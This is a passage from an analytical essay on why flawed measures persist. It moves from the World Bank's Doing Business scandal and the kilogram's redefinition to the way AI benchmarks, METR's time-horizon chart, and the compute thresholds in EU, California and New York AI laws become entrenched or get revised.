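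None of this ended the ranking. In October 2017 a draft showed China falling from 78th to 85th, while the Bank was negotiating with its member countries, including China, for more capital. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what happened next. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) report that aides to Kim asked for China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which was 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that for political reasons. The team then tried using only the better of China's two cities, but this also raised other countries' scores. Finally, the team changed three of China's data points, which raised its score by less than one point and returned it to 78th.

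The lawyers concluded that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders, had pressed for these changes. They found no proof that Kim had ordered any of them. Djankov told them he had no part in revising the report. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes Georgieva as saying she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

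According to Machen and colleagues, staff changed data again for the report published in 2019, raising Saudi Arabia's score to put it ahead of Jordan as the most improved country and leaving out three reforms in Azerbaijan that the team had already checked. Djankov said the Azerbaijan decision was correct. The Bank also sold governments advice on improving their business rules, sometimes on the points that the ranking scored, so it had an interest in seeing its clients rise in the ranking.

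Employees reported the altered data internally in June 2020, after Djankov had left, and the Bank suspended the ranking that August. The World Bank (2021) announced the end of the ranking on 16 September 2021, in a statement whose first sentence called trust in its research "vital". Campaigners had attacked the ranking for years, and the Bretton Woods Project's *Global civil society achieves significant victory* (2021) claimed the decision as a success for them. Their criticism may have weakened support for the ranking, but the timing suggests that the altered data led to its end. Alfaro's panel had finished its report two weeks before the announcement, and it recommended a major overhaul without the ranking, not abolition.

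The Bank's prestige helped spread the ranking, and the Bank later dropped it to protect that prestige. Managers had tolerated a doubtful method for 13 years, but figures that staff had changed to please a member country threatened the credibility of everything else the Bank published. The Bank could act quickly because it owned the measure and no treaty or national law depended on it. The case therefore offers little guidance on how to remove a measure that is written into law.

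The replacement, Business Ready, separately scores the quality of regulations, public services, and how efficiently the two work in practice. The World Bank's *General Methodology* explains that the first two scores rely on experts' answers, while the third uses surveys of firms. These surveys address the largest gap in the old method. The first edition covered 50 economies in 2024 and the second covered 101 in 2025, with a full edition planned for 2026.

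People still look for winners under the new design. Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, the Reuters report on the first edition, opened with the three economies that had come top. The Bank is also revising the method during the first three years. This is sensible for a new measure, but it makes the early scores harder to compare, which was also a complaint about the old measure. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* recommends updating such indicators "at regular and predictable intervals" to take account of new research and experience in the field.

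### The measures that nobody writes about

The most serious objection to this subject is that its cases are a biased sample. Flawed measures that lasted a long time make good stories, so people write their histories. They rarely write about a measure that a famous person proposed and everyone ignored, or an early standard that turned out to be right. Studying only the measures that lasted cannot show how often prestige keeps a bad one in use.

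Suppose scientists and governments have adopted 1,000 measures, 800 of them with an eminent sponsor, and 10% of each group stay in use long after critics have exposed serious faults. Eminent sponsorship makes no difference in this example, but a historian who collects only the entrenched measures will find 80 with eminent sponsors and 20 without, so prestige will seem to explain most of them. To compare the share of each group that survived, the historian also needs to count the measures that disappeared.

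A prestigious sponsor doesn't guarantee that a measure will survive. Cattell's mental tests at Columbia lasted only seven years despite his standing, and the depression scale of Britain's Medical Research Council lost out to one whose creator had struggled to get it published. These two cases don't establish a failure rate.

A fair sample would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as every depression scale published in journals between 1950 and 1980. Researchers would record each sponsor's standing at the time of publication, not the fame that a successful scale brought later. Judges who did not know the sponsors would rate each scale's faults. The researchers would follow every scale to the same date and note whether users had dropped it, revised it or kept it unchanged. They would treat scales still in use as unfinished cases, since a delay of 22 years so far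 may become 50.

Matching would also help, since well-known sponsors can usually afford larger trials and a famous scale may survive because it is better. The study of dead scientists used matching, comparing each dead star's field with similar fields around living stars. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 10% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 measures in each group. The table has only 12 measures, chosen because they make good stories.

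The table can still show how particular measures fell, because that depends on the records of each case. It cannot show how likely a new measure with a respected sponsor is to become entrenched, and the delays it lists are probably longer than those for measures in general.

### The kilogram

An early standard can also be sound, and the body that maintains it can replace it in an orderly way. In 1875, 17 countries signed the Metre Convention, which set up a General Conference on Weights and Measures to decide on units. In 1889 the Conference defined the kilogram as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder stored near Paris, which gave the cylinder strong official backing.

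Around 1990, specialists found that the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram and its official copies had drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms in a century. Nobody could say which had changed, because the cylinder weighed exactly one kilogram by definition. The remedy was to define the kilogram through the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics, which laboratories could use to check a mass without travelling to Paris.

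The advisory committee on mass set its conditions for redefining the kilogram before the results were in. At least three independent experiments, using more than one method, had to agree on the Planck constant, each with an uncertainty of no more than 50 parts in a billion and at least one with no more than 20. In 2014 the General Conference on Weights and Measures decided that the evidence was not yet good enough. The member states voted for the change in November 2018, and it took effect in May 2019. The new definition kept the kilogram the same size, so shops and factories had nothing to adjust, but electrical laboratories had to shift the volt by about one part in ten million.

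The same vote fixed the charge of the electron at exactly 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The Conference had already fixed the speed of light in 1983, when it redefined the metre, so errors in an experiment that once measured that speed now appear as errors in length.

Replacing the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram took almost 30 years from the discovery of its drift, longer than it took to end the World Bank's Doing Business report. The delay did little harm, because the error was too small to affect most users and the General Conference on Weights and Measures met every few years with the power to act. The American poverty line has had no such body, and people would have noticed any change to it, because a higher line counts more people as poor.

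## How AI benchmarks become the standard ones

The General Conference can decide what a kilogram is, but nobody has similar authority over the tests AI developers use. Researchers publish hundreds of new benchmarks. Most get little use, but a few become tests whose results reviewers and customers expect every developer to report.

AI benchmarking owes a lot to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which paid for much of the early work on AI. Researchers kept promising more than they delivered. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes how DARPA tested whether research teams were making progress in the late 1980s, after deep cuts in funding. It required the teams to work on the same concrete problem with the same public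 data, and scored them on examples they had not seen. DARPA had the money and authority to make this the norm. Modern benchmarks add a public leaderboard that ranks models by score.

### From release to requirement

A benchmark often becomes standard after a developer reports a new model's score on it and the model becomes popular. Rivals who want to compare their models with the popular one then have to use the same test, which may be one the developer created. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. They point out that the developer may have picked the test for convenience, without expecting it to become a standard.

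Chance can play a large part in which benchmarks become standard. For decades, image-processing engineers used the same photograph of a woman, known as Lena, as a test image. It came from the centrefold of the November 1972 issue of Playboy, and the most credible account is that a laboratory needed a picture when someone walked in with the magazine. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, became the reference for computer vision after the unforeseen success of its annual contest, which began in 2010.

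Reviewers then turn a popular benchmark into a requirement. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) note in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that researchers often need a record score on a well-known benchmark to get published, which gives them a reason to reuse a familiar one even when another would suit their problem better. Investors, journalists and policymakers also treat scores on the best-known benchmarks as shorthand for how good a model is.

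Benchmarks resemble keyboard layouts in that each new user makes the standard more attractive to the next. But a developer can run twenty benchmarks and publish all the scores, while a typist can hardly use two layouts at once. Adding a better test therefore takes little effort and doesn't require giving up the old one. If switching were the only obstacle, we would expect benchmarks to change much faster than keyboards or bank rules.

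### Who makes the popular tests

Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly papers spread over the available datasets in 133 research tasks, such as recognising faces or judging the sentiment of a text. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded which datasets and benchmarks each paper used. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure economists use for income inequality, which is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median task in 2020 had a coefficient of 0.60. Five datasets that shared 100 uses as 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 would have the same coefficient, with the correction for small samples that the researchers applied. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they found that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, though by less in research on language.

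"Reduced, Reused and Recycled" traced about 43,000 uses of datasets to the institution of the last author of the paper that introduced each dataset, and found that a small number of elite institutions had produced the dominant ones. The data end in mid-2021, before today's chatbots, so the finding describes an earlier period. It also doesn't show whether researchers chose those datasets because of the institutions' names, because elite institutions can also afford to collect more data and label it better.

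*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a test of prestige. Its list of 3,765 benchmarks included the failures, which histories of famous measures leave out. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. Ott and colleagues then compared 20 heavily used datasets (a median of 14 papers each) with 20 that had hardly caught on (a median of two), all with first results from 2018.

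| Attribute | 20 popular datasets | 20 unpopular datasets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% | 0.024 |
| Own leaderboard | 35% | 0% | 0.002 |
| Task types covered (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Separate tests within the benchmark (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Launched as part of a competition | 10% | 15% | 0.322 |
| Institutions involved (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.310 |

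Ten of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a top institution, compared with four of the unpopular ones. This fits the idea that prestige matters, but the evidence is thin. The team considered seven attributes, so a cautious statistician would want a p-value below about 0.007. The team also used one-sided tests, which only look for a difference in the expected direction. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.05, or 0.10 when testing for a difference in either direction. The leaderboard result is stronger and points to convenience, since a leaderboard saves users from having to collect rivals' scores.

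Ott and colleagues also thought people at top institutions might design more useful datasets. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to release the same benchmark under different authors' names, much like the experiment that changed the author's name on a finance paper.

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) examined 134 language model benchmarks from a public registry. The United States, China and Britain produced 83% of them. The researchers also gave each benchmark an "authority" score based on its citations and its popularity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and divided the score among the institutions behind it. The top institution held about 31% of all authority, and the top three held nearly half. By comparison, the most prolific model developer made only 17% of the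 models in the study.

These figures have several limitations. For each author, the team gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the paper's title and year and asked for an institution and country, instead of looking up where the author worked. The team didn't merge different names for the same institution. The registry admitted only benchmarks with a public paper, code and data, which favours projects in English.

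The headline Gini coefficient of 0.89 is also hard to interpret. Cebrian and colleagues present it as the inequality of authority among institutions, but they report almost the same figure, 0.889, for the number of benchmarks per country, and their checks on the authority score start from 0.675. The score uses logarithms, so a benchmark with 10,000 citations counts for only about twice as much as one with 100. An institution therefore gets a high score mainly by helping to write many benchmarks rather than by owning one that nobody can avoid.

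All three studies found that a few well-resourced institutions produce a large share of the tests in use. None shows that a bad test lasted longer because a famous laboratory had made it.

### Which flaws last because the test is established

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticised benchmarks, and sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, tests that don't measure what their creators claim, commercial pressure, cheating and rapid ageing. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, add newer evidence, including a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or had no definition, and for just under half the creators reported no validation.

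Many of these flaws can occur even in a benchmark that nobody uses. The table separates them from the flaws that a test's success prolongs or worsens.

| Flaw | Example | Does being the standard test make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear construct | Tests of stereotyping that never define a stereotype | No, the flaw is there from the first day |
| Shortcuts | A model "recognised" collapsed lungs on X-rays by the drain that doctors insert to treat them | No |
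| Answers in the training data | In 2023 GPT-4 solved easy programming puzzles posted before 5 September 2021 and none posted later | Yes, because a well-known test spreads across the web |
| Designed for older models | Several popular tests predate chatbots | Yes, because people want scores they can compare with earlier ones |
| Tuning for the test | Meta used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks | Yes, because only a test that buyers watch is worth the effort |

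RealToxicityPrompts, which Branford and Kraft discuss, is the clearest case of a flawed test surviving as the default. It measures how often a language model produces hateful or abusive text, as judged by an automatic scoring service called Perspective API. Critics have documented biases and conceptual faults in this method, yet it became the accepted standard. Larger collections of tests include RealToxicityPrompts, so a developer who runs a whole collection reports a toxicity score without having chosen that test. Perspective API is due to close, and after that nobody will be able to produce new scores the same way.

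Commercial interests are easier to document than deference. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it advertised the model's result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which neither organisation disclosed publicly until the announcement. Their agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems was only verbal. The score may have been accurate, but outsiders had no good way to check it. Like the banks that modelled their own risk, OpenAI had the most to gain from the result and was involved in producing the measure.

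### One evaluator's graph

The benchmark that has shaped public debate most in the past two years came from METR, a small non-profit that evaluates AI models, rather than from a technology company or a famous university. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) proposed describing a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long skilled people need for them.

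METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which it predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of their successful attempts, or uses estimates where it has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

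Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people four hours, and its odds of success fall by 40% each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then 0.6 to 1 on eight-hour tasks, a success rate of 37.5%, and 1 to 0.6 on two-hour tasks, a rate of 62.5%. An 80% success rate requires odds of 4 to 1, which the agent reaches only on tasks of about 37 minutes. Its time horizon is therefore four hours if it must succeed 50% of the time, but about 37 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time.

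A four-hour horizon means that an agent is predicted to complete about half of the test tasks that take people four hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for four hours, because agents usually finish much faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all four-hour jobs. The test tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the people who set the human times were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

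Forecasters liked the measure because it let them compare models from different years. Ordinary benchmarks make this difficult, as *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains, because a test that challenged a model in 2019 is trivial now, and a test that is hard now would have given every 2019 model a score of zero. Rating tasks by how long they take humans puts all the models on one graph. The length of the tasks models could complete doubled steadily, about every seven months.

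People outside METR soon built on its time-horizon benchmark. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a newsletter explainer on AI policy, describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad survey of the scientific evidence on AI. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the recent trend to estimate a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. By February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that on some days the whole tech world seemed to be waiting for the next update.

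Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to find out how much of the public evidence about AI progress comes from METR. Of the 71 quantitative results he collected, 52 did. That overstates the dependence on METR, because he chose his sample partly to study METR's measure, and the 52 results appear to be two figures (for 50% and 80% success) for each of 26 models. Counting each model once lowers METR's share from 73% to about 58%. His main point, that results from one set of tasks and one scoring process are not independent, still holds. A mistake in the tasks would affect them all, much as a wrong figure for the viscosity of air affected every oil-drop experiment.

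The meaning of the vertical axis is also in dispute. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, which forecasters need to know to predict the speed of progress. Binet had the same worry about his scale. METR addresses this by using hours, which have a fixed size, but a 16-hour task isn't necessarily twice as hard as an eight-hour one.

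METR's reputation explains little of this success. Its earlier work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on risk assessments probably led specialists to take the measure seriously early on. But the measure also addressed a question that tests from far larger laboratories did not, and critics could examine its data and code.

### The time horizon reaches its limit

The measure was becoming outdated within a year. In January 2026 METR replaced the task set with a larger one, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the long-run doubling time was unchanged at 196 days. This is partly because the comparison kept the old estimates for the earliest models. For seven models measured with both sets, Costa found that the differences between models are larger on the new one. A model with twice another's horizon on the old tasks would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new ones,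 though seven models are too few to estimate this precisely. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

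Extending the range is expensive. To time a task that takes a week, METR has to find several skilled people who will each spend a week on it, and some will fail. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this problem is general. They say that only questions near the limit of what AI models can do reveal differences between them, and that fewer people can write such questions as the models improve. They also argue that private organisations will spend too little on good tests because most of the benefit goes to others. Their theoretical model supports the argument, but their evidence on the price of expert work comes from a company that supplies it.

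In November 2026 METR reported that the abilities AI models need for AI research and development were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR announced the measure's limits itself, so in this case no early authority hid them.

### How quickly tests come and go

Benchmarks normally become less useful as models improve. SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, appeared in 2019 because models had caught up with its predecessor, GLUE. Within 18 months, models passed the human score on SuperGLUE too. Ott and colleagues classified 1,079 histories of record scores by how the scores changed over time. In 378 of them, the score came close to its highest value early and then hardly changed.

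If every leading model scores 98% on a test, developers have little reason to keep using it, because no company can advertise a win and researchers can't show that a new method is better. The commercial interest that encourages tuning for a popular benchmark therefore also helps to remove it. Hamilton's depression scale never lost its users this way, because no drug ever produced a perfect result on it.

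It is also easier to introduce a new AI benchmark than it was to introduce a new depression scale. Psychologists expected a new scale to agree with the old one, which was one of the biases that protected older instruments. Benchmark makers usually advertise that a new test gives different results, above all that current models fail it.

Cebrian and colleagues' count of 134 benchmarks partly supports this picture. Their list of the most influential benchmarks shared two tests with the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and none with the revised version. People keep citing a test for years after they stop relying on it, so measuring influence by citations makes the field look more locked in than it is. Their estimates also suggest that concentration has been falling by about 14% a year, though this could be due to chance.

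They also ran a simulation that resembles the Pólya urn. Evaluators usually choose an existing benchmark, with a chance proportional to its popularity raised to the power 1.5, and occasionally create a new one. If no new benchmarks appear, one takes over completely. If even a few appear, concentration falls sharply, while penalties for overused tests make little difference. The exact threshold for this drop seems doubtful, because it works out at about one new benchmark in a run of 10,000 choices. The general lesson that new benchmarks matter more than complaints about old ones fits the history of benchmarks better.

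Concentration on a few tests also has benefits. A small laboratory can compare its model with a large company's without building its own test, and readers can quickly check a claim of progress. Some of these benefits are lost when tests change quickly. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has a successor, MMLU-Pro, with different questions and more answer options, so a score of 70% does not mean the same thing on both. Costa estimates that linking the two scales precisely would take more than 20 models tested on both, and he had six.

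Some old tests remain in use. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998, still has a public leaderboard although the best methods get about 99.87% right. A benchmark's name can also outlast the original test, as with GLUE and MMLU, which gives the makers of a successful benchmark a head start with the next one. But none of this compares to the American poverty line, which has lasted 61 years. For most single benchmarks, lock-in is weak and brief. It is stronger when a test is part of a larger collection that people run as a whole, as RealToxicityPrompts is.

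### The habit of testing this way

The method that DARPA promoted has lasted much longer than any test built on it. A typical benchmark gives a model a fixed set of questions, scores the answers automatically and reports a single number. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that the makers had defined in advance, and 79% mainly reported the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. On benchmarks that don't make this distinction, a model that gives mildly rude answers can get the same score as one that gives instructions for a weapon.

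So many different tests share these flaws that one dominant test can't be responsible for them. The test makers inherited a way of testing that suits questions with right answers and applied it to harm, which depends on who uses a model and what they do with it.

This habit meets the conditions for entrenchment better than any individual benchmark does. It is a poor way to judge harm or usefulness in practice. Better methods exist, such as experiments with people at work, expert review of a model's whole output, and monitoring after release, but they are at a disadvantage. Costa's 71 results included 62 benchmark scores and four field experiments. He was mainly looking for benchmark data, but the imbalance is still large.

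Automatic benchmarks remain standard mainly because they take less time and money than the alternatives. A developer can run one in a few hours and repeat it with every new version, while a field experiment takes months and may describe a model that customers have already stopped using. The alternatives also don't produce a figure that fits on a leaderboard. Automatic benchmarks are good enough for checking whether a change improved a model, which is what DARPA designed them to do. DARPA's authority helped establish them, but few people use them today for that reason.

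Regulators need to know which benchmarks to trust. Eriksson and colleagues warn against using citation counts as a guide to quality. A regulator who picked the most cited benchmarks would tend to get older ones, whose answers are the most likely to be in models' training data.

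## Which AI measures the new laws fix and how they can be revised

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws covering the most advanced AI models, but so far none of them names a benchmark. The numbers in these laws are amounts of computation and money.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. A model falls in this group if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't observe that without testing every model, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, regulators presume that a model has such abilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to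 train it. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, like multiplying two decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days.

The computing threshold in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. Legislators didn't prescribe the thresholds or the tests. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. Once a large developer publishes a framework, however, it must follow that framework, and each violation can cost up to $1 million.

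New York's RAISE Act originally used a test that combined 10²⁶ operations with computing costs of more than $100 million. Legislators replaced this test with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states' frameworks and transparency reports are identical, but that New York has created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a similar framework, also inspired by California's.

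By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which Transformer compared that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Text | What it fixes | Who tests | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A number (10²⁵) and a duty to test | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission can amend the number |
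| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A duty to use at least state-of-the-art evaluations | The developer and, with exceptions, an independent evaluator | The chairs who drafted it asked for a review about every two years |
| California, SB 53 | Two numbers (10²⁶ and $500 million) and a duty to publish and follow a framework | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | A state department recommends changes each year, and the Legislature decides |
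| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition of covered models and the same framework duty | The developer, with the same disclosure | The Legislature can amend it, and the new office can write rules |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations set up under the regulator | Not yet law |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Evaluations set up under the regulator | Not yet law |
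| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Those evaluators | Not yet law |

### Where California's number came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Eight months later California adopted the same number in almost the same words, and New York then gave up its own test to match California.

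The order's authority probably helped, since it gave state legislators a figure they did not have to invent or defend. But the figure stayed in use after the White House dropped it, so respect for the White House can't be the reason it lasts. It lasts because computation is easy to count, developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, and a company working in several states would rather deal with one definition.

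SB 53 could make this advantage last. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and should aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. These aims are sensible, but they favour computation over any measure of what a model can do, because a test score exists only after training. Only the verification criterion might help a rival measure, since outsiders can't easily verify a count of computation. Thompson's third condition for path dependence was that better instruments are at a disadvantage, and legislators have written part of that disadvantage into the review.

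### What the EU threshold is supposed to measure

The people who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules on systemic risk. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the AI Act's threshold may have suited the handful of models it covered when the Act passed, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. By April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

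A rising number of models would be only a nuisance if regulators had plenty of staff. But as the Commission prepared to use its new powers over these models in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit could assign three people to each of ten models, but with 200 models, each person would have to cover five or six.

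The threshold can also miss models as capable as those it covers. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach the same ability. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024, developers would need 10²⁵ to match it in 2026 and 3.3 × 10²⁴ in 2027, well below the threshold.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the number is meant to measure. If the Act is about the most advanced models, as the chairs insist, the 2027 model rightly drops out because others have overtaken it. If the concern is what a model could help someone do, it is as dangerous as it was in 2024. The chairs' reading implies raising the number over time, and the other reading implies lowering it. California's measure has the same problem, and the state's legislators, like Kuznets and Orshansky, pointed out this main weakness at the start. In the findings of SB 53, they accepted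 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this might need another law.

### Who decides what is state of the art

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk using methods that reflect the state of the art. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show how they comply with the Act, and the Code repeats this requirement for almost every step. It describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Its examples of methods, which it does not rank, include benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something.

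Under this wording, a company can't keep relying on a test after a clearly better one appears. If drug regulators had required state-of-the-art depression scales, a company could not have defended Hamilton's scale merely by pointing to the FDA's list, though it could still have argued that the most widely used scale in the world must be the state of the art.

An AI developer may make the same argument. Suppose it has to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its test of hacking ability is good enough. Validation studies would be the best evidence, but the makers of many tests have not done any. It is easier to show that other leading developers and well-known evaluators use the same test. Once the Office has accepted that argument from one company, the next has a stronger case for the same test. Each company can see which test the others chose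 but not how carefully they checked it, which is how an informational cascade begins.

The Code's list of qualifications for evaluators has a similar effect. One way to qualify is to have designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or "widely used", so designing a popular test helps someone qualify as an expert. The list is only indicative, and a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field also counts, so newcomers can qualify too.

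Companies that sign must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. One applies if a company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one, for example through a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. The other applies if a model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one, apart from minor increases, on benchmarks of general ability and of the particular risk. The developer must also know of no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous.

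If a hacking benchmark has become too easy, the new model and the reference model may both score 98% even though the new one is a much better hacker. The Code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a margin for measurement error. Still, any model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no other grounds for concern. New frontier models will usually beat those older ones by a wide margin, so they will not qualify. The exemption matters more for cheaper, smaller models, whose developers have the most reason to avoid paying for an outside evaluation.

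A regulator with enough experts could check all this for itself. The chairs asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and warned that nobody in the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. An office that can't run the tests has to rely more on the reputation of whoever ran them.

### Tests that companies describe as standards

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) explains how a company can earn such a reputation by writing tests. A technical standard is normally a way of doing something that experts work out together and a recognised body approves. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting procedures and rules for balancing the interests of the people involved. In most industries the standard comes first, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. AI companies publish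 the evaluation first, and people come to talk about it as if it were the standard.

In this way a company that publishes tests for child safety, bias or election misinformation can present itself as an authority on those subjects, although it has shown only that it can write a test. Abdu and Jacobs quote OpenAI's description of itself as "leading the way in safety", with its work on all three as examples. Governments have encouraged people to confuse the two. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations at the centre of its work.

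Abdu and Jacobs also criticise a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with that of testing cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money to develop it. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation and leaving technical experts, mostly in industry, in charge. The statement may have that effect, but Amodei's comparison was accurate.

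Their evidence shows how companies talk about evaluations, but not that this talk led any lawmaker to adopt a test. The laws passed so far give some reason to doubt that it did, because none of them names a company's test. The risk is greater at the next stage, when officials have to decide whether a particular method is good enough.

Abdu and Jacobs worry at least as much about the opposite of entrenchment. New benchmarks appear constantly and nobody agrees on which to use for what, so a company can choose those that suit it. Entrenchment could follow if companies choose freely now and regulators later accept what most of them chose.

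The usual solution is a standards body, but standards bodies are slow. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two main European standards organisations for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. At the long-run pace that METR reported, a doubling every 196 days, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would have grown about eightyfold in that time.

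The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and points companies to the Code instead. Unlike the Code, a harmonised standard gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, so they have a reason to want one eventually. Whichever test is most familiar when a standard is written will be more likely to be included.

Abdu and Jacobs don't think turning evaluations into formal standards would be enough, because industry often dominates standards committees too. They want experts in the relevant harms and people affected by AI systems to help decide what a test should measure. This would address the fault in Thompson's discrimination questionnaires, whose developers seldom asked respondents what was missing. It would also take time and money, and participants would have to master technical details that companies know best.

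### Acting early or waiting

Legislators deciding whether to fix a measure now face what Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues describe as a dilemma about evidence in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI changes so fast that an early response could entrench ineffective policies, but delay could leave society exposed to serious harm. They think SB 53 can reduce the problem, because it requires companies to disclose what they find and legislators can use the results. They also expect California's early choices in implementing the law to shape its approach for years.

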